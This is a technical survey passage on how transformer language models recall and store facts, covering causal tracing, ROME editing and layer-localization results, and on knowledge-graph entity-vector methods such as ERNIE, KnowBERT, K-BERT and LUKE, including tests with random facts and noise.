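When a model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a high probability, the slots and neurons of its feed-forward layers carry out only part of the process. Several groups have followed this process layer by layer, partly in the hope that finding where a fact is located would help them decide where to change it or add a new one. Their results are largely consistent on the order in which a model uses the subject and the relation, but much less so on whether a fact has a location. In the most direct test, tracing a fact gave almost no help in choosing a layer to edit.

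### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces causal tracing, which damages the subject's name and then checks which hidden states can restore the right answer. The method uses three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers store every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The probability of "Seattle" usually collapses.
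3. In the restored run, they start from the noised embeddings again, but at one token and one layer they put back the hidden state from the clean run. The layers above then compute as usual. They repeat this for every token and layer.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. Let $P_{*,h}(o)$ be its probability when the researchers restore the hidden state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

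$$\text{TE}=P(o)-P_*(o),\qquad \text{IE}(h)=P_{*,h}(o)-P_*(o)$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers). The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. That token is the first that can draw on the subject's whole name, such as "Space Needle". Restoring states near the top of the model at the last token of the prompt also brought back the answer, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there.

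The researchers then restored only what the feed-forward or attention layers add. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. As Hase and colleagues point out, these tests restore several adjacent layers at once, so they identify a range of layers rather than a single layer.

Another variant restored a hidden state but kept that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of it. Doing the same with the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers take in a vector for the subject and add the subject's properties to the hidden state, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of these middle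 layers could store any fact equally well.

The trace gives direct evidence about hidden states but only indirect evidence about weights. The state at layer 15 contains everything the first fifteen layers added, so its effect does not show which of them supplied the fact.

### Writing a fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis on the weights by writing new facts into a single feed-forward layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat the layer's second matrix $W$, whose columns are the slots' values, as a memory in which $Wk\approx v$. The key $k$ is the whole list of coefficients that the layer computes for a token, and $v$ is the layer's whole output. A fact therefore involves every active slot, not just a few knowledge neurons.

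Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key $k_*$ is the average of the coefficients at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name. To find the value $v_*$, the researchers search by gradient descent for a layer output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a". They then replace $W$ with

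$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator of $\Lambda$ cancels. The matrix $C$ records which coefficients tend to be large, and which tend to be large together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including $C$ shifts the change towards slots that other text seldom uses.

Suppose a layer has two slots and $k_*=(1,1)$. Slot 1 is often strongly active in ordinary text and slot 2 is not, so let $C$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,\,1)$ and the denominator is 1.25. The value of slot 1 moves by 20% of the required change and the value of slot 2 by 80%. The name "Space Needle" activates both slots, so the layer's output for it changes by the full amount, while the output for a text that activates only slot 1, to the same degree, changes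 by a fifth of that.

The table gives results for editing 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL. The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test such edits. In the first two columns, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The third column shows how often the old answer remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects where it is still right, such as Marseille after an edit that moves Paris out of France.

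| | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method here whose edits carry over to paraphrases without changing many neighbouring facts. The scoring is lenient, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not more probable than every other word. Fifteen volunteers who judged text from the edited models found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

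ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with Seattle as its subject need separate edits. This is consistent with the failures Niu and colleagues found when they reversed an edited sentence. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several adjacent layers and can edit many facts at once.

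Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers, and the edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This is close to the peak of the causal trace, and they took the match as confirmation that the facts are stored there. However, both peaks are averages over many facts.

### Three stages of recall

Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, but it shows less about how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Each model completed all its prompts correctly, for example "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The researchers describe recall in three stages.

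First, the early layers add related information to the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues multiplied the hidden state of the subject's last token by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". After removing common words, they found that close to half of the top words in the upper layers also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with 4.1% when they used the average of the name's embeddings. Removing the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers cut this share in the later hidden state by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

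Then the relation reaches the last token. To test this, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to chosen parts of the prompt by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, which gave those parts zero weight after the softmax. They did this in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the drop peaked in higher layers.

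Finally, attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token whose top word was the model's eventual answer. The feed-forward layers did this in an overlapping 31.3% of prompts. Attention does more than copy the top word in the subject's hidden state, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average before extraction. Extraction also depends on the first stage, since giving attention the subject's hidden states from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

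In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested the order in which the relation and the entity determine the answer in four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method takes the last token's hidden state from one prompt and puts it into another at the same layer. For example, the receiving prompt might be about the capital of France and the state might come from a prompt about the language of Japan. In the middle layers, the result is usually "French", so the state has transferred the relation but not the country. In the late layers, the result is "Japanese". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the transferred state began to determine the relation at about layer 10 and the country at about layer 20. The gap was between 10 and 16 layers in all four models.

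The country is present much earlier at its own token. Replacing that token's hidden state in the early and middle layers changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, but only in 2% to 4% in the late layers, when the last token already has the information. Agarwal used short fill-in prompts, some about grammar rather than facts, so the order may differ in longer text.

For facts that also depend on a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that the year affects the answer by two routes in four open models. It changes the hidden state of the subject, and it also reaches the last token directly, where feed-forward layers use it to favor the answer that was correct at that time. Both routes contribute in most prompts, and their effects add together.

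### Facts in attention heads

According to Meng and colleagues, feed-forward layers store facts and attention moves them. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads store some facts as well. A head's value and output matrices combine into one matrix that determines what the head adds after attending to a given token. Multiplying this matrix by the word vectors on both sides ranks the output words for every input word. Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the top ten words for any token of the subject's name.

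They found such a head in 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the matches were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them. The calculation is approximate, because a head in the running model receives enriched hidden states, not plain word vectors. But the result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which models still learned facts after every feed-forward layer was removed.

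The balance between attention and feed-forward layers may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, the early feed-forward layers had the largest effects at the subject's last token, as in the original study. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the early attention layers had large effects too.

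Follow-up tests by Choe and colleagues gave conflicting results. When they restored a hidden state in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but held the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values, the effect of restoring it fell by only 8%. Holding feed-forward layers at their corrupted values reduced the effect by 84%. But when they removed the attention outputs completely over five adjacent layers, the subject's hidden state produced far fewer related words. They trust the removal test most, because when attention layers are only held at corrupted values, information can get around them through other attention layers.

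Another explanation is possible. Early attention also combines the tokens of a name, so that "Needle" becomes part of "Space Needle". A model that cannot combine them cannot look up the right subject, wherever it stores the fact. Removing early attention would therefore reduce the number of related words even if all the facts were in the feed-forward layers.

The role of the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token is better established. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle site in models that fill in masked tokens over several steps and attend in both directions. The effects were weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models, and Qwen again showed a secondary contribution from early attention.

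### Tracing effects do not predict edit success

If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, an edit should work better in the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect. To test this for individual facts, Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

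The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, even though one would expect it to be positive. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits in that range worked.

The researchers then predicted edit success with regression models and compared the values of $R^2$, the share of the variation that each model explains.

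| Information used for the prediction | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. However, much of the 0.947 probably reflects poor results at the last layer, where an edit to the subject's token can hardly work because no later attention layer can carry its result to the end of the prompt. At every other tested layer, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain.

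The other experiments by Hase and colleagues make the conclusion more secure. They used three more editing procedures, including ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, and four more tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left room for tracing to explain more, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to produce the right answer from a noised subject, which is nearly the same set-up as causal tracing but has little practical use.

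Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still see value in causal tracing, which helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better when applied at that token than at others. They tested short English statements on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

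Later work suggests that tracing is a poor guide partly because its result changes with the wording. In tests with *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting and editing models, tracing three sentences that link the Eiffel Tower to Paris gave peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose its layers, reports a shift from layer 8 to layer 14 after a Qwen3 model was trained to follow instructions. The peak also depends on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in GPT-J, the peak is in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of it.

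There is some evidence that tracing helps to choose where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. For a model that handles images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. The layers chosen by tracing did better on four of five measures, but on three of these by less than half a percentage point. Both studies compare groups of layers by their average results, so they can be consistent with the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a particular fact does not help to place the edit for that fact. An average trace may still rule out a poor range of layers.

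### Several paths to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly and whose answers were a single token.

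The correct answer to the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" is "German". The researchers first copy the hidden state of "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, so that the subject gets no further processing. They then look for the lowest layer they can copy from while the model still answers "German". This was layer 4.6 on average in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, though a few facts needed layer 15 or 20.

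Next, they test which layers up to that point are necessary. They run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English", and feed the hidden states from this run into the layers they want to skip. If the model still answers "German", those layers were not needed for Merkel. A greedy search starts from the embeddings and makes the longest jump that keeps the right answer, then repeats this from the layer it has reached. For Merkel, it jumps to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

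The average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embeddings as the first step, so most facts needed several layers. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, because 78.6% of the paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. Most Llama paths used every layer up to the point where the answer became available.

The researchers then continued the search past that point and found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much higher, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. In about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced a third working path.

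The last state on a path is necessary but often not sufficient for the right answer. Replacing it and all higher states of the subject with those of the other person eliminated the right answer in more than 99% of cases on the first paths. But when the researchers kept only this last state and used the other person's states in the layers below it, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Evidently, other tokens also use the subject's earlier states. This makes it hard to identify a single hidden state, let alone one set of weights, that contains the fact.

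Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain why tracing and editing disagree. If recalling a fact takes several transformations of the subject, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. The explanation is plausible, but they did not edit any weights to test it.

The greedy search can miss paths, so the shares of 80.1% and 82.7% are probably too low. More importantly, the alternative paths appear only when the researchers interfere with the run, and there is no proof that the model uses them normally. Their position also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the right subject rather than the wrong person's state, the average Llama alternative ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9, while the first paths hardly changed.

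### Choosing where to add knowledge

If a method adds facts to the middle feed-forward layers and the model then answers correctly, this shows that later layers can use the added facts, but it isn't evidence that pretraining stored similar facts in the same place. A strong trace for old facts in a layer is also not a sufficient reason to add new ones there.

It is safer to choose a layer by trying several and measuring the results, as Park and Jo did. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using the gradients for the old and new answers to select a layer, which takes less computation. Methods that add slots, such as Kformer, also require a choice of layer.

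Recall does limit that choice somewhat. A new key for a subject has to match the hidden state at the end of the name, where the whole name is available. Its value must also be added at an early enough layer for attention to carry it to the end of the prompt. Agarwal found that in Llama-3-8B, the subject's ordinary hidden state has lost most of its influence after about layer 20 of 32. Vectors optimised to change the answer can work in later layers, since ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J. A value added at the last token of the prompt can also act later, but its key then has to match a hidden state that already combines the subject with the relation.

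Adding a fact about a subject the model doesn't know is also easier than correcting an existing fact, because a correction has to outweigh everything the original weights still contribute to the old answer. If the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found are active in normal use, blocking one path to the old answer may leave another open. A test of a corrected fact should therefore use varied wordings and check whether the old answer comes back.

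## Feeding entity vectors from a knowledge graph into the model

Most knowledge-aware transformers from 2019 to 2021 came before the research on where a model stores facts, and their designs don't depend on it. When a sentence mentions Ireland, the system looks up an entity vector for Ireland and adds it to the computation. Several keep the entity vectors fixed and continue training the transformer, whereas later methods usually freeze the transformer.

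### From triples to vectors, and from names to entities

TransE, which Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, is the best-known way to turn a knowledge graph into vectors. It gives every entity and every relation a vector and trains them so that, for a true triple, subject plus relation lands close to the object: $s+r\approx o$. Training compares each true triple with a false one, made by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity, and minimises

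$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma+\lVert s+r-o\rVert-\lVert s'+r-o'\rVert\big)$$

where $s'$ and $o'$ belong to the false triple. The loss reaches zero once the false triple misses its target by at least $\gamma$ more than the true one does.

Suppose Ireland is $(1,2)$ and the relation "capital" is $(2,-1)$, so their sum is $(3,1)$. If Dublin is at $(3,1)$, the true triple fits exactly. If Paris is at $(2,3)$, the false triple (Ireland, capital, Paris) misses by $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.2$. With $\gamma=1$ the loss is zero, so training doesn't change these vectors.

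The vector for Ireland does not directly contain Dublin, because getting from one to the other requires the vector for "capital". The rule also makes some entities harder to distinguish. For example, James Joyce and Oscar Wilde were both born in Dublin, so "Joyce + born in" and "Wilde + born in" should land on the same point, which pulls the two writers' vectors together.

The system must also work out which entity a name refers to, a task called entity linking, since "Darwin" can be a naturalist or an Australian city. In *Entities as Experts*, Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020) describe a linking failure. When asked which early aviator flew a plane named Jason, their model linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek myth and answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson.

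### ERNIE and KnowBERT

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, wanted to help BERT with sentences such as "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind". A model that doesn't know the title refers to a song can't tell whether the sentence describes Dylan as a songwriter or an author. They ran TransE on part of Wikidata, with about 5 million entities and 24 million triples, to get a vector of 100 numbers for each entity. An existing tool, TAGME, links names to entities when the model is applied to a task.

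ERNIE's lower six layers work like those of BERT. In each of the upper six, the tokens attend to one another and the entity vectors separately attend to one another. A fusion layer then combines each entity vector $e$ with the hidden state $w$ of the first token of its name:

$$u=f(W_tw+W_ee+b),\qquad w'=f(W_t'u+b_t),\qquad e'=f(W_e'u+b_e)$$

The inner vector $u$ combines the token's hidden state with its entity vector, and the layer uses $u$ to compute a new hidden state $w'$ and a new entity vector $e'$. For a token without an entity, the term $W_ee$ drops out. The formula does not include relation vectors, so ERNIE receives the entity vector for Ireland but not the relation vector that links Ireland to its capital.

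To train the new parts, Zhang and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia text in which names were linked to entities. They also added a task in which the model had to pick the right entity for a name from those in the passage. For this task, they hid 15% of the links and replaced the entity in another 5% with a random one.

Among relation-classification tests, ERNIE improved on BERT most clearly on FewRel, where a model must name the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 88.32, compared with 84.89 for BERT. ERNIE's score fell to 85.79 when Zhang and colleagues left out the entity vectors during fine-tuning, and to 85.62 when they left out the entity-prediction task. Most of the gain therefore required both the vectors and the task. On GLUE, a set of general language tasks, ERNIE did about as well as BERT.

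Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, built the linker into the model. Their system, KnowBERT, inserts a module between layers 10 and 11 of a 12-layer BERT. For each possible mention, a dictionary supplies up to 30 candidate entities, each with a prior probability $p_k$. The module combines the hidden states of the mention's tokens into one vector $s$. A small network then scores each candidate from $p_k$ and the dot product $s\cdot e_k$. The module drops candidates below a threshold, turns the remaining scores into weights $a_k$ with a softmax, and adds the weighted average of the entity vectors:

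$$s'=s+\sum_k a_k e_k$$

If "Prince" scores 2 for the musician and 0 for the royal title, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Every token in the text then attends to the updated mention vectors, so information about Prince can reach words far from the name.

KnowBERT's vectors for Wikipedia entities come from the encyclopedia's text, not from a graph. Peters and colleagues tried vectors derived from Wikidata relations in early experiments and saw no improvement. A second version of the model uses WordNet, a dictionary whose word senses form a graph, and a third uses both Wikipedia and WordNet.

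"Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations" tested recall on 90,000 Wikidata facts written as sentences, such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler", with one of the two names masked. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it first would score 1. The base version of BERT scored 0.09, while KnowBERT scored 0.22 with WordNet, 0.26 with Wikipedia and 0.31 with both. WordNet mostly covers the meanings of words and contains little about who founded which company, so much of the gain probably comes from something other than the added facts.

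### K-BERT and LUKE

*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2019) inserts triples into the sentence as words instead of using entity vectors. A sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". An ordinary model would process this text poorly, so K-BERT makes two corrections.

One concerns word order. The word "is" keeps position 3, which it had in the original sentence, although two inserted words now precede it. "CEO" also gets position 3, because it too follows "Cook". The other correction is a visibility mask $M$, which K-BERT adds to the attention scores:

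$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}+M}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An entry of $M$ is 0 if one token may attend to the other, and otherwise $-\infty$, which blocks attention. "Apple" and "Cook" can attend to each other, but "Apple" and "China" cannot. Information about Apple still reaches the rest of the sentence, because "Cook" attends to "Apple" at one layer and other words attend to "Cook" at the next.

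K-BERT has the same parameters as BERT and uses triples only during fine-tuning and inference. Adding 13,864 medical triples raised the F1 score for finding medical terms in Chinese health records from 92.5 to 94.2. Triples had no significant effect on judging whether reviews were positive, a task that needs no outside facts. On legal questions, K-BERT without the mask did worse than plain BERT, so added facts can hurt performance when they affect the whole sentence.

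*LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) extends RoBERTa's vocabulary with 500,000 Wikipedia entities. The model receives each entity as an extra token with the same position as the entity's name in the text. It learns the entity vectors from Wikipedia, without a knowledge graph, by predicting masked entities and using hyperlinks to identify which entity a name refers to.

Words and entities attend to each other in the same layers, but the query matrix depends on the types of both tokens. Before scaling, the score of token $i$ for token $j$ is

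$$(Kx_j)^{\top}(Q_{ab}\,x_i)$$

where $a$ is the type of token $i$ (word or entity) and $b$ is the type of token $j$. This gives four query matrices instead of one. Because Yamada and colleagues could not afford to pretrain the model twice, the three new matrices start as copies of the original and change only during fine-tuning. They raised F1 from 72.2 to 72.7 on TACRED, another test of naming relations, and from 94.7 to 95.0 on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a supplied passage.

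The table compares F1 scores on TACRED and on Open Entity, where the model predicts the type of a marked entity, such as person or place.

| Model | Open Entity | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| ERNIE, built on BERT-base | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| KnowBERT, built on BERT-base | 76.1 | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| LUKE, built on RoBERTa-large | 78.2 | 72.7 |

With no added knowledge, RoBERTa-large roughly matches KnowBERT, though it has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base. Naming the types of the two entities in the input also raises KnowBERT's TACRED score. K-Adapter, which trains adapters on a frozen RoBERTa, came within 0.7 points of LUKE on both tests.

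LUKE's gains are not due to longer training, because RoBERTa hardly improved when Yamada and colleagues trained it for the same number of extra steps. But looked-up knowledge probably doesn't explain them either. LUKE receives actual Wikipedia entities on only one of the study's five tasks, SQuAD. On the others, it gets a blank entity or a task marker at the name's position, so any benefit must come from what the transformer learned about entities in pretraining. Even on SQuAD, leaving out the entities lowered F1 by only 0.2 points.

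### Memories that the model learns from text

In *Entities as Experts*, Févry and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch with a memory of one million entity vectors after the fourth layer. For each mention, the model forms a query $q$ from the hidden states of the first and last tokens, $x_{\text{start}}$ and $x_{\text{end}}$. It finds the 100 entity vectors $E_j$ with the highest dot products and adds their weighted average to the hidden state of the first token:

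$$q=W_f[x_{\text{start}};x_{\text{end}}],\qquad x_{\text{start}}\leftarrow x_{\text{start}}+W_b\sum_j a_jE_j,\qquad a_j\propto e^{E_j\cdot q}$$

A normalisation step follows. Wikipedia's hyperlinks identify the right entity for about 12% of mentions, and training pushes $q$ towards that entity's vector. For the other mentions, the model learns what to read without an entity label.

*Entities as Experts* answered closed-book TriviaQA questions with an accuracy of 43.2 with its memory and 37.7 without it. The comparison is fair because the model without the memory had almost the same number of parameters. That model also had an entity table, but used it only to choose the final answer. *Entities as Experts*, with 367 million parameters, scored 53.4 on the test set where T5, with 11 billion, scored 50.1. However, T5 had to generate its answers as text, while *Entities as Experts* picked an entity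 from a list.

Févry and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of graph vectors with learned ones, using 200,000 entities and vectors of length 100. The model scored 24.2 on TriviaQA with frozen TransE vectors in its memory, and 30.9 with vectors that started at random and were learned along with the model. Starting from TransE and then training the vectors gave 30.6, so the graph didn't help with answering questions even as a starting point. Starting from TransE did give the best result on entity typing, 75.1 against 74.5, perhaps because Wikidata records types well.

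Storing one vector per entity has drawbacks. The model did much worse on answers that occurred fewer than 100 times in its training text, and it could not handle entities outside its fixed list. Each vector also summarises everything the model has learned about an entity, without storing individual facts separately.

*Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) added a second memory made of triples. A learned matrix combines the vectors of a subject and a relation into a key, and the value is the set of matching objects. Given "Charles Darwin was born in ___ in 1809", the model forms a query from the final hidden states at the gap. The query should match the key for (Charles Darwin, born in) and retrieve the vector for the United Kingdom. If a key has several objects, a second query weights them. The model thus receives the vector for the answer, whereas ERNIE would receive only the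 vector for Darwin.

Because the memory builds its keys and values from existing entity vectors, one can add or change a triple without further training. Verga and colleagues added facts about pairs of entities that had never appeared together in the pretraining text, and the model could then answer questions about them. When they replaced facts with versions that contradicted the pretraining text, the model could give the altered answers. An answer that changes with the stored fact is much better evidence that the model uses the memory than a higher average score would be.

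de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Mention Memory*, went from one vector per entity to one key and one value per mention. Their table covers about 150 million mentions in English Wikipedia. A separate encoder reads each passage and produces the key, which indicates the kind of information available, and the value, which holds what the passage says about the entity. The main model compares a query for each name in its input with all the keys, takes the best matches and adds a softmax-weighted average of their values to the hidden state.

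A version with two such memory layers can look things up in two steps. For "What is the nationality of the hero who killed Medusa?", it can first retrieve information about the hero and then use the result to search for his nationality. During pretraining, de Jong and colleagues blocked all memories taken from the passage the model was reading, since it could otherwise have copied the masked words. New knowledge can be added by running the encoder on new text and storing the results. They report that the model could then handle entities it had never encountered, without retraining.

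### Random facts and noise in place of the right ones

The gains of ERNIE, KnowBERT, K-BERT and LUKE raise the question of whether these models use the facts they receive. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on 12 datasets in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*. They fine-tuned each system normally, with facts that matched the text, then with facts drawn at random from the same source in both training and testing, and finally with Gaussian noise. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs. The scores without added facts come from earlier papers.

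| System and task | No added facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | not reported |

In the first three rows, the scores with matching and random facts differ by less than the variation between runs. KnowBERT's accuracy on a test of word meanings was also similar, at 69.53% with matching knowledge and 69.25% with random knowledge. ERNIE's scores on TACRED were nearly equal too, at 63.79 and 63.73, but they varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

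Fu and colleagues also took an ERNIE model fine-tuned with matching entities and replaced them with random ones at test time. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of its predictions stayed the same. Nearly 80% of TACRED examples have no relation to find, which makes agreement easier, but a model that relied on the entity vectors would still have changed its predictions more often.

FewRel is the exception, with matching facts scoring 2.25 points higher than random ones. This is close to the 2.5 points that Zhang and colleagues lost when they left out the entity vectors. Fu and colleagues consider the result risky because the vectors may reveal the relation that the model has to name. FewRel's sentences express Wikidata facts, and TransE makes the difference between two entity vectors resemble the relation between them. Zhang and colleagues had removed the related facts from the graph beforehand, but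 TransE can still place two entities correctly using other triples. Even if the vectors do leak the answer, the result shows that ERNIE can use them when they bear directly on the task.

Fu and colleagues suggest that random facts and noise work as well as they do because the knowledge source is too large and tangled for a model to interpret during fine-tuning. The model would then treat whatever it receives as noise, which can help by discouraging it from memorising its training examples, much as data augmentation does. In their runs with ERNIE on Open Entity, matching facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and allow for others.

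Alternatively, the models may have already learned the knowledge during pretraining. ERNIE, KnowBERT and LUKE were all pretrained with correctly linked entities, and Fu and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning and the test, so a gain from pretraining would remain even with random facts. This can't explain the K-BERT result, because K-BERT starts from plain BERT weights, so it is the strongest evidence for the noise explanation. However, K-BERT's baseline comes from another paper, and a difference in set-up could account for part of the gain. LUKE's baseline is even less informative because it is BERT-large, while LUKE builds on RoBERTa.

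The choice of tasks matters too. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, and a sentence often makes clear whether a name in it belongs to a person or a place. Removing LUKE's entities lowers its score by only 0.2 points, so replacing them with random ones can't lower it much. Closed-book questions are a harder test of added facts, and on these the memory in *Entities as Experts* raised the score by 5.5 points. Whitehouse found that knowledge-enhanced models improved fake news detection when their knowledge base was relevant and up to date. If the facts acted only as noise, it should make no difference whether they were relevant or current.

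As a remedy, Fu and colleagues replaced the large graph with a much smaller one. They took each entity's title and type from Wikidata and a broader concept from WordNet, which has about 117,000 concepts, and added all three to the end of the text. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the addition is "Grumpy Cat cat animal". They then used BERT-base to compare matching additions with random ones.

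| Task | BERT alone | Matching concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 | 75.09 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 | 61.04 |

They conclude that pruning the source makes the model use the facts, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference is clear on FewRel, but ERNIE with its full graph already passed the control there and scored slightly higher. On Open Entity, the difference of 0.38 points is within the variation between runs, and on TACRED the scores with random concepts had a standard deviation of 8.84. In a trial, ChatGPT answered 46 of 50 questions correctly with the concepts and 44 without them.

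The finding applies to facts supplied during fine-tuning, in BERT- and RoBERTa-sized models. Fu and colleagues say that adding knowledge can work, and point to successes in pretraining. Their control remains useful because it is easy to run and separates the effect of a fact from the effect of the extra components used to add it.

### Graph vectors and current models

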